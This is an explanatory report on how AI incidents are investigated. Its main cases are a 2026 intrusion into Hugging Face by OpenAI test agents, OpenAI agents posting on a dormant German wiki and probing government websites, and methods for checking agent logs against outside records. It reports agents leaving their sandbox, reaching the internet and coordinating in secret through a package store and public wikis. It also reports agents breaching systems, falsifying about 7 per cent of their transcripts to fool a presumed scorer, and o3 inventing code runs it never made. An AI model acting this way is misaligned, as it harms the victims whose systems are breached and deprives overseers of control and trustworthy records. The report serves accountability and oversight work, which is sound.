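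Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its report, published in January 2024, found that Cruise had tried to play the full video at the meetings, but that poor internet connections had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Staff had decided to rely on the video and did not mention the dragging aloud, even though more than 100 employees already knew about it. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had intended to deceive them.

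The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, found that Cruise's written crash reports had omitted the dragging. A bad connection might explain what officials missed in a meeting, but not this omission. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. This admission is stronger evidence of intent than the conclusions of a law firm paid by Cruise and its parent company.

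Evidence from the street could also have exposed the omission. Firefighters freed the woman from under the car several metres beyond the point where it had first hit her, which did not fit an account that ended with the car braking. Officials could also have asked for the video file before the meetings and watched all of it themselves.

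## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, had signs of an intruder in its systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had the records of the AI agents that had broken in. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands on a computer and act on the results. For several days, neither company knew that the other held records of the same event. Tesla and Cruise, by contrast, held almost all the records of their cars' crashes.

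OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. Many of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of them in its tests, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. Some of the agents also reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

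Three reports describe the intrusion. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. On 26 August, OpenAI published its own report, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an outside investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know which model had powered the agents. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

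On 19 July one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about unusual requests involving the package store. OpenAI traced the requests to an ExploitGym run and began stopping the tests less than six hours after the alert. It saw no connection with Hugging Face at that point. The agents behind the alert were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI says this activity played no part in the earlier break-in.

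Responders then examined files that agents had stored in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials (secret keys that give access to a system) there and contacted Hugging Face about replacing them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face added that it had found the hostname of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account in its own evidence.

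A credential is a long random string, so two investigators are very unlikely to find the same one by chance. But two unrelated attackers can steal the same credential, and the agents had collected some that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the public internet. OpenAI does not say whether the two matching credentials had been exposed this way, only that the match made a common incident "possible". The same doubt applies to the outside account, whose login details had also leaked. The hostname is stronger evidence, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use the name of a server inside OpenAI. All three matches would be expected if OpenAI's agents were responsible, while any other explanation requires several coincidences.

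Hugging Face's public disclosure had included none of these details, so OpenAI could not have tailored its findings to match them. OpenAI also had good reason to hope that its agents had not carried out the intrusion.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings about the agents. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed agents reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages through the package store, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after heavy traffic from agents had caused an outage of the store, responders found evidence that somebody had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, and the tests resumed on 7 July. All this comes from OpenAI's own report. These admissions are more believable than OpenAI's assurances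 because they count against the company.

### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

The agents attacked Hugging Face from a "sandbox", an isolated computer for running code. A customer of the cloud provider Modal had set it up, and it belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it. Hugging Face then matched the commands in those logs to records from its own platform.

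Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a total of about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 clusters, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. Of these, 7,677 took place on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

Agents had encrypted some of this material. Hugging Face deciphered most of it with the help of an open-weight AI model, which anyone can download and run. It had first tried commercial models for its log analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

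The sandbox logs recorded the commands the agents gave, while the platform logs could show what effect those commands had. The difference matters because most of the 17,600 actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reports. The total therefore shows how much the agents attempted but is a poor measure of the damage.

Neither set of logs was safe from interference. The agents had full control of the sandbox, and they gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems. When both sets record the same action, that is good evidence it happened, because an agent would have had to alter two records on different companies' machines to fake it. If an action appears only in the sandbox logs, they show at most that an agent attempted it.

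The reconstruction is weaker as evidence of what the agents did not do. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five datasets belonging to customers, all apparently related to security tests like ExploitGym. But the company had recovered only some of the sandbox logs, and the missing ones may have recorded access to more datasets.

Gaps may also explain a disagreement over when the agents took control of the sandbox. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the first command with full control that Hugging Face recovered ran at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI gives 08:30 for the first time agents ran code there and 11:34 for the first confirmed full control, which means only that investigators found no earlier evidence of it. Hugging Face had logs from the sandbox, so its earlier time is probably more accurate.

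Hugging Face also could not tell how many agents it was dealing with. It referred to "the agent" in its timeline, although it had described a swarm of sandboxes in its first disclosure. The outside investigators later estimated that about 700 agents had taken part.

### Tracing messages to transcripts

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt carried out the outside investigation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they describe working at OpenAI for six days, in three visits between late July and mid-August. Their main sources were a copy of the agents' main message board, which contained over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's run, including its reasoning text, its actions and their results.

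OpenAI had selected the transcripts, so the investigators needed to know how many relevant ones were missing. They could check this using the message board, because each post should appear both on the board and as an action in the agent's transcript. A message with no matching action suggests that a transcript is missing or incomplete.

The investigators first tried this with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They picked 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only 3 of the 15 to an agent in their set. OpenAI searched harder and found 6. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

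OpenAI responded with 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it had searched for any ExploitGym agent whose transcript mentioned the message board during the week of the incident. This selection method is better because nobody has to decide in advance what a suspicious action looks like.

The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them. They attributed six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, and could not attribute the last one. (Their table of results adds up to 101.) From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, though a sample of 100 is too small to rule out a figure slightly below that. They also estimated that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90 per cent of the activity.

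The messages they could not match exactly help explain the difference. Three appeared on the board between half an hour and three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended, which suggests that the transcripts had been cut short. Two others came from a single agent whose computer had been reset, which erased part of its transcript and its memory of the same period, but the messages remained on the board. When the agent next looked at the board, it noted in its reasoning that it saw messages it had written but did not remember sending.

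This test cannot detect agents that never used the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face alone would have posted no message to sample, and OpenAI's search would not have picked out its transcript. The investigators also found agents exchanging information elsewhere, including through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the messages sent through the package store. The investigators thought this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully.

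Agents could also have deleted messages from the board. The investigators saw agents try to do this but saw none succeed. However, OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that hosted it. The agents therefore had the time and means to remove messages after the period under investigation.

### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts gave only approximate times for the start and end of each run, and none for individual actions. To work out the order of events across hundreds of agents, the investigators looked for points where an agent had seen the time, for example in a reply from a website. They estimated the times in between by counting steps. If an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again at 10:20, with nine steps in between, they would place the fifth step at 10:10.

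They tested this by hiding a known clock reading and estimating it from those nearby. Over about 139,000 trials, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because clock readings tend to come in groups, so a hidden one usually had another close by. The worst estimate was about nine hours out.

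In a second test, the investigators asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, from records they did not have themselves. An agent had seen a clock at ten of them, and the investigators had estimated the times of the other ten, which fell in between. The clock readings were accurate to within a few seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes. The test was small and did not cover the beginnings and ends of transcripts, where errors could reach hours.

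The resulting times are close to those in OpenAI's report for three important events.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | About 09:40, 10 July | 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data | About 04:40, 11 July | 04:38 |
| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | About 16:00, 11 July | 16:07 |

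The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from the two companies' timelines, and OpenAI drew on their investigation for its own report. The reports also differ on what the agent found in the first row, where OpenAI counts 14 credentials and the investigators mention two.

Hugging Face's records offer a more independent check. The company cut off the intruder on 13 July, and in transcripts from that day agents remarked that their credentials had stopped working. One agent guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

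### Falsified transcripts

Some agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. The agents' reasoning suggests they were trying to fool an automated scorer, which they believed would read the transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI was not using such a scorer.

All the cases the investigators found were small tests that were easy to spot. The investigators could not rule out subtler cases, because a successful falsification would leave nothing odd in the transcript. An early search for deception had also missed all of this falsification, and the later search that found the 96 transcripts missed at least one agent that the investigators already knew had falsified its record.

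However, the investigators argued against large-scale falsification on the grounds that agents usually develop a technique in stages and discuss it with each other. If some agents had learned to rewrite their records without leaving evidence, the investigators would expect to see moderately skilled attempts as well, and they saw none. They also noticed no messages boasting about succeeding, but they had not searched thoroughly for them. The argument makes widespread falsification unlikely, although a few well-hidden cases could still exist.

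OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and thought a scoring model would probably have used similar transcripts. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different logs. Otherwise, the specific examples should carry more weight than OpenAI's general denial. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before it was published, so they could not ask about the discrepancy.

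A better test would compare the transcripts with Hugging Face's platform logs, action by action. An agent that disguised a command in its transcript would still have left the real command's effects on another company's servers.

### What the agents were looking for

Hugging Face concluded that the agents attacked it to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI describes the attack in much the same way. Wijk and colleagues, however, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

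Hugging Face based its view on what the agents did and which files they opened, but those files would have interested an agent whether or not it was looking for answers to steal. The transcripts add the agents' stated reasons. They also show that agents had already worked out how to produce the flags but did not submit them, because they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. A stolen answer would have had the same problem, which makes theft of the answers a less likely motive. This supports the investigators' reading without relying entirely on what the agents said about themselves.

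Other conclusions about motive are less certain. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agents had made every destructive request to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. He took this as a sign that they were mapping what they could do and were not "trying to break things". He may be right, but an intruder that wanted to find out quietly what it could destroy would do the same.

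In its first disclosure, Hugging Face also mentioned separating real damage from "decoy activity", which implies an attempt to mislead its staff. Later investigators found that the agents often tried to get past automated security checks but rarely reasoned about deceiving people. Since most of the agents' actions failed, some of the supposed decoys may have been failed attempts.

### Analysis by AI agents

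The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

The analysis agents often did poor work. One left out a large part of the data when it made a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it as harmless diagnostics. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis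 agent to review the case, it suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, powering about 5 per cent of the agents involved. The unreleased research model powered nearly all the rest. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst was risky because a model that sees nothing wrong with an action may both take it and fail to report it. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught one. Hugging Face's own reconstruction was partly protected from this problem because it used another developer's model.

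How much this matters depends on how easily a person can check the finding. When an analysis agent claims to have located the action that posted a message, a person can look up that line. The count of 93 traced messages could therefore be audited, even though an AI agent did the tracing. There is no such line to look up for the claim that a search of 1,300 transcripts found almost no attempts to deceive humans. The estimate that 700 agents joined the attack can be only partly checked, because a person could check a sample of the agents included but would struggle to find those left out.

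### Access on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. OpenAI itself added one of them, whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. The scope excluded the agents' use of message boards during training in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The outside report therefore does not examine why staff let the tests continue after the alert of 27 June, which matters more to OpenAI's responsibility than the agents' messages to each other.

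OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private version had over 100. The investigators could request data but not retrieve it themselves, and they could not run new tests on the research model that had led the attack because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI had the most to lose and held the records, as Tesla did after the Key Largo crash.

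METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. A more serious concern is that METR depends on AI companies to invite it in. The investigators acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from allowing future investigations affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. Readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

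They reply that they stand by their substantive conclusions. They state at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to those conclusions. They also credit OpenAI with answering their questions openly and providing more data when they asked. The history of the transcripts supports this last point. OpenAI could have published after the first visit, with 285 transcripts and a warning about completeness, but it confirmed that the set was inadequate and then supplied a much better one.

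OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. It also says its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI is the only source for that claim, and the monitoring was tuned after the intrusion. Checking OpenAI's claims was outside the investigators' scope.

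### Who can demand the records

The investigators saw the transcripts because OpenAI invited them. After an air crash in the United States, the NTSB can take the recorders and demand documents from the manufacturer. No US agency appears to have the same permanent role for AI incidents.

Prosecutors can demand records if they open a criminal case. Schneier asks why OpenAI does not face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988 and led to its author's conviction. The comparison is imperfect, because Robert Morris released his program on purpose and the Act generally requires intentional access. A prosecutor would need to show what people at OpenAI knew and intended, so the most useful records would be staff messages about the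 alerts in June and July. The outside investigators were not asked to examine those messages.

Hugging Face could sue and obtain records through the courts, as the plaintiffs did in the Tesla case. Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas. Both routes depend on someone choosing to sue or investigate, and may begin long after computers have overwritten their logs.

Newer AI laws give regulators only limited means to check a company's account of an incident. California has required large AI developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026. These reports are the companies' own accounts, and the law may not cover a break-in like this one because it defines incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers to demand information about general-purpose models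 and to evaluate them. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not apply to the unreleased model that did most of the damage.

In July, METR had described how an independent investigation of an AI incident could work. Its proposal covered three subjects that the August investigation left out: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. But METR cannot require companies to take part.

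Proposals for a permanent investigating body often take the NTSB as their model. The closest US precedent in computer security is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022 to study major breaches. It had no power to compel evidence, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. A new body would need that power over both the victim and the developer. It could then collect both companies' logs before they were lost and compare them, without waiting for one company to ask about a stolen credential that the other had already replaced.

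## AI agent activity discovered from traces on other people's websites

OpenAI let outside investigators read its agents' transcripts after the Hugging Face intrusion. Four other researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, went looking for stray agents after news of the intrusion, but had only what agents had left on public websites. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which they published on 4 September 2026, argues that AI agents had flooded a German-language wiki, that OpenAI had run the agents, and that the agents were cheating on a timed task. The evidence for each claim has to be judged separately, because the researchers could be right about only some of them.

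### Messages on a dormant wiki

A wiki is a website that visitors can edit. DseWiki, a 25-year-old wiki for programmers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. It publishes its visitors' internet addresses. It also stores every edit longer than 64 characters, so the researchers could rebuild most of the pages a moderator had deleted.

The first of the new posts, on 24 May, were lists of links. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, recounts that a human moderator cleaned them up as spam on 2 June. Activity jumped on 16 June, and the researchers counted about 13,000 edits over the next week. According to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, the moderator was removing around 100 pages a day while the accounts created about 400, and restored the wiki's front page nine times. The edits stopped abruptly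 on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

The moderator's efforts are good evidence that the site was flooded with posts, but not that AI agents wrote them, since the pages looked like ordinary spam. The pace and content of the posts are better evidence of agents. The busiest week averaged more than one edit a minute, day and night, and the accounts used more than 3,700 names over the whole period. The accounts also responded to events. One noticed the deletions and warned the others, and 14 minutes after somebody posted a technical tip, another claimed to have used it. A spam program that posts fixed text could not respond like this, and a team of people large enough to keep up this pace would have had no obvious motive.

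A person could still have told a language model to post on the wiki. The pages would look much the same either way, so they can show that agents wrote the messages but not whether anyone asked them to.

### Linking the agents to OpenAI

About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone can choose such a name, and dpa's *OpenAI-KI missbrauchte deutschsprachiges Wiki für Austausch* reports that the agents also posed as an administrator under a nearly identical username. Many of the names contained a date, apparently because the task gave each agent a different, randomly chosen date as "today". These dates make the names more convincing, because a prankster would have had little reason to add them.

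Microsoft Azure IP addresses accounted for 98.5 per cent of the roughly 17,000 edits on DseWiki. OpenAI rents computers from Azure, but so do many other customers, so the addresses are consistent with OpenAI being the source but don't establish it.

Requests to read the pages were more specific. Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a request from an address that OpenAI lists for the tool its models use to open web pages. The researchers counted 380,901 such requests in June alone. OpenAI's lists change, so an investigator needs the list as it stood on the day of the visit. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Scales Up Crawling & Bots For The Holidays* (2025) described OpenAI adding many new blocks of addresses in one month. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks internet attacks, has also attributed some unlisted addresses to OpenAI because they were next to listed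 ones, a weaker inference than matching a listed address.

Even a perfect match shows only that somebody was using OpenAI's models. An outside customer could have run them on rented Azure computers. The researchers thought this unlikely because running thousands of agents for six weeks would have been expensive, the tasks did not appear among public tests, and the safeguards OpenAI applies to customers would probably have blocked some of what the agents tried.

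The visits from OpenAI's network were better evidence. From 21 June, 13 addresses registered to OpenAI visited the wiki, with browsing patterns like a person's. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, and they stopped the day after the first visit. If the stop was unrelated to the visits and equally likely on any day that month, the chance of it falling on the day of the first visit or the next day would be about 2 in 30. Somebody imitating OpenAI's agents would have had no reason to stop then.

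The researchers attributed another 42 addresses to OpenAI staff because the visitors behaved similarly, but this attribution is less certain. Their first version called the visitors' addresses "OpenAI-related", while collusion.wiki's later version called them employees' addresses. The earlier wording is safer because a registry identifies a network, not the person using it. The visits peaked on 26 June, four days after the agents had stopped. This timing is consistent with staff reviewing an incident, but also with staff sharing a link to a strange site that repeatedly mentioned their employer.

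### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI first said that it could not respond to a report it had not seen. But Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* also quotes Reuters as reporting that OpenAI, based on its own analysis, disputed that the activity was attempted hacking, so the company evidently already knew something about the episode.

The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*. The admission establishes that the agents were OpenAI's, since the company had nothing to gain by claiming them falsely. However, dpa notes that OpenAI confirmed none of the details, and Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company did not say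 when it had learned of the activity.

Unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Readers cannot question these sources, but the visitor records support their claim by suggesting that somebody at OpenAI had seen the wiki more than ten weeks before the Reuters report. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. A dated copy of that incident report would help establish when the company knew.

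### The task behind the messages

The agents' posts describe a test given in rounds, usually of five questions each. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes, then 65 seconds for a later question. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent that could find a posted answer during the break would have a large advantage.

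This explains why the accounts posted answers and asked what was coming next. Ordinary scraping does not explain these posts, because copying data from websites doesn't require leaving answers for strangers. Hundreds of posts also fit the same unusual timetable, so it is unlikely that one confused agent invented it.

The researchers could not tell whether the test was part of training or an evaluation, and could not see the agents' instructions or private reasoning. They believed OpenAI had meant the agents to read websites but not write on them. Von Arx told Reuters it was "extremely unlikely" that OpenAI had wanted the agents to do this. The agents' messages about restrictions make that a reasonable inference, but the instructions would be better evidence.

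### More sites, and the risk of imitation

Within hours of the report, volunteers began finding similar messages elsewhere, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). A Reuters story carried by Euronext reported ten or more further sites. Fortune (2026) describes about 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about an Iowa cancer statistics task.

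Anyone could copy the agents' names and phrases once the researchers had published them, so a match dated after 4 September is weak evidence. An earlier match is much stronger evidence if the site itself recorded the date. One trace that would be odd to forge appeared on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. The page showed tens of thousands of requests to one campus news address, and the agents had left their queries for FBI crime data in the log.

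Searching for known phrases finds only agents that write like the ones already found. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI for a list of all the sites its agents had used. Outsiders could use such a list to count the sites they had missed, much as the investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion used messages to find missing transcripts.

### Records from a website scanner

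Urlquery.net is a security service that opens a web address for a user and keeps a report of what happened. Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, looked for AI agents in these reports. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) identified tens of thousands of scans that apparently came from AI agents looking for data.

The lab traced the activity back to 6 March, when something was trying to obtain Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It first asked for the data directly, then tried more elaborate approaches as each one failed. An ordinary scraper usually repeats a programmed request, so this change of approach suggests an agent, although a persistent human programmer might do the same. Thousands of later scans used the same technique, which makes a human much less likely. The lab graded its evidence as weaker for bursts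 of simpler requests from November 2025, some of them for theme park statistics.

In three cases between 25 May and 21 June, the agents probed a site for security weaknesses as well as asking for data. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*, the New Mexico probes followed failed attempts to get a photograph. Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any probe had succeeded, but they had only public scans, so they could not rule out success elsewhere.

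They linked the Data USA and Australian probes to the wiki agents by their targets, tactics and timing. Data USA is open to everyone, so an interest in it is weak evidence of a link. The timing is stronger evidence, because the scanner traffic collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity. The two sites kept their records separately, and a shutdown at OpenAI would explain both declines. The lab did not make the same direct link for New Mexico.

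A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, by Cable and colleagues, also reported failed hacking attempts against a US Department of Education site and Library and Archives Canada. The Department of Education site received more than 200,000 requests on 17 June, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). The requested data appeared to match a question about school counsellors and race-related bullying from DeepSearchQA, a set of test questions published by Google.

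That match is good evidence of what the agents were doing, but it makes it harder to tell whose they were, because any developer can run a public test. Transluce said it could not confidently attribute the two attempts to OpenAI. Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say* reports that OpenAI acknowledged unexpected contact with other US government sites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Census Bureau. This makes OpenAI's involvement at the Department of Education more plausible but does not confirm it.

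A volunteer report of 14 October, one of the later entries in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, found that models called MiniMax, GLM and Grok, none of them made by OpenAI, had tried to get past website restrictions during runs of public tests. It did not establish that any had succeeded. An investigator therefore cannot attribute an agent to OpenAI just because it behaved this way. Even identifying the model would not identify the operator, since developers let other people use their models.

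In two other October reports, both the model and its operator were unknown. One report was about searches of five historical newspaper archives, and the other was about attempts to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. Those attempts matched a question in Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of expert knowledge. The match suggests their purpose, but thousands of people could have given an agent that question.

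### Fifty-five institutional websites

On 1 October Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, reported that OpenAI's agents had taken data from the websites of 55 organisations between March and 20 September. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, lists the FBI's crime data site, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic among them. Most of the data was public.

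The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* reports that the company did the work in 48 hours using only public records. The company inferred from the requests that the agents were researching health and other statistics, possibly for an evaluation. Its findings overlap with Transluce's, but both organisations examined activity involving urlquery.net, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated investigations.

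Asymmetric also found that some records were missing or inaccessible. Its co-founder Pippa Thompson said it was "possible" that agents had deliberately covered their tracks. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* reports that the company could not distinguish this from a side effect of the restrictions in a test, although the headline presents the hiding as fact. A missing record is evidence that it was removed or that access was limited, but it is weak evidence of motive unless somebody can read the agent's reasoning from that time.

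OpenAI replied that it was reviewing its models' activity and notifying organisations the activity might have affected. It said most of the activity was "routine research tasks". This reply fits Asymmetric's general account but does not confirm all 55 sites. The SEC, also on the list, said nobody had accessed private information.

The evidence for the main cases can be graded as follows.

| Case | An agent acted | Which company ran it | What it was trying to do |
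|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Very strong | Strong from traces, then confirmed | Strong on the task, weak on its instructions |
| Data USA and the Australian institute | Strong | Fairly strong, through the wiki agents | Strong on the data sought |
| University of New Mexico | Strong | Weak | Fairly strong |
| US Department of Education | Strong | Weak | Fairly strong, from a public test question |
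| Library and Archives Canada | Fairly strong | Weak | Weak |
| Asymmetric's 55 sites | Fairly strong overall, less so for any one site | Moderate | Moderate on research, weak on hiding |
| Scans from November 2025 | Weak | Very weak | Moderate |
| Newspaper searches | Moderate | Unknown | Moderate |

### When the developer knew first

Traces on other people's websites did not reveal the most serious of the Australian intrusions. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public medical information got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said the agent had accessed public and non-public files. The portal was not among the three hacking targets in Transluce's first report.

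OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had emailed a public address and that the message took another five days to reach the country's cyber security officials, according to Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, which relays a Financial Times report. The 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to find the intrusion and any delay in reporting it, and only the company's internal records could show how long each lasted.

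The government's main reassurance was that the portal held statistics and no individual medical records, which officials could establish from the portal itself without relying on OpenAI. Establishing whether the agent reached other systems is harder and depends on how complete the government's access logs are.

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three of its Claude models had breached the live systems of three organisations. Nairametrics' *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (2026) reports that the company attributed the breaches to a configuration error that gave the models internet access during security tests. Some of the tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

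In both cases the developer's admission is strong evidence that its agents were responsible. Anthropic's count of three is less certain, because a company can report only the breaches its own review finds. Anthropic's explanation of the cause also depends on test settings it controls. The three organisations' server logs could confirm when the models got in and what they reached, as the Medicare portal's logs could in Australia. They could not show whether a fourth organisation had missed a breach.

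## Testing AI logs, self-reports and monitors against independent records

In April 2025, Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway, and when questioned it made up explanations, including that it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT. Transluce knew the claims were false because the model had no way to do what it described.

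Most agents now have tools, so a false claim is usually about something the agent could have done but didn't. A tester needs an independent record of what the agent did to catch such a claim, and can use the same record to check the agent's log and any monitor watching the agent. The agent's claims, its log and the monitor each need a separate check, because an agent with an accurate log may still tell its user that it ran tests it had skipped.

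### Choosing, recording and matching events

Before seeing any results, the tester should define which events to count, such as emails sent, files changed or commands run. The tester should then pick events at random from the independent record. Events picked from the agent's log cannot reveal omissions, because all of them were logged. The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion avoided this problem by sampling the agents' message board.

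The outside record has to be kept where the agent can't write to it. Qin, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents can alter their own logs. Even an unaltered log depends on the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools and usually writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks. The model found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and the results from another company's model agreed.

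Some developers seal their logs. Each entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry, so editing an old entry breaks all the later hashes. But Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) explains that an operator can delete a day's entries and recalculate the hashes, leaving a file that looks intact. An outside party can detect this by regularly storing the number of entries and the latest hash. Those stored records don't help if the harness never logged an action or logged it falsely. Dai and colleagues made a harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in 14 others, and all 28 logs passed the seal check.

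*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking an agent's claim against the system that holds the authoritative record. If an agent claims to have changed a flight booking, the tester should look in the airline's database.

Records are easiest to match when both contain the same identifier for each action. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which sets internet standards, proposes that every participant keep its own audit record and pass on shared context so that others can link the records. Without a shared identifier, the tester has to match on time, recipient and content, and allow for differences between clocks and for requests that the software sent twice.

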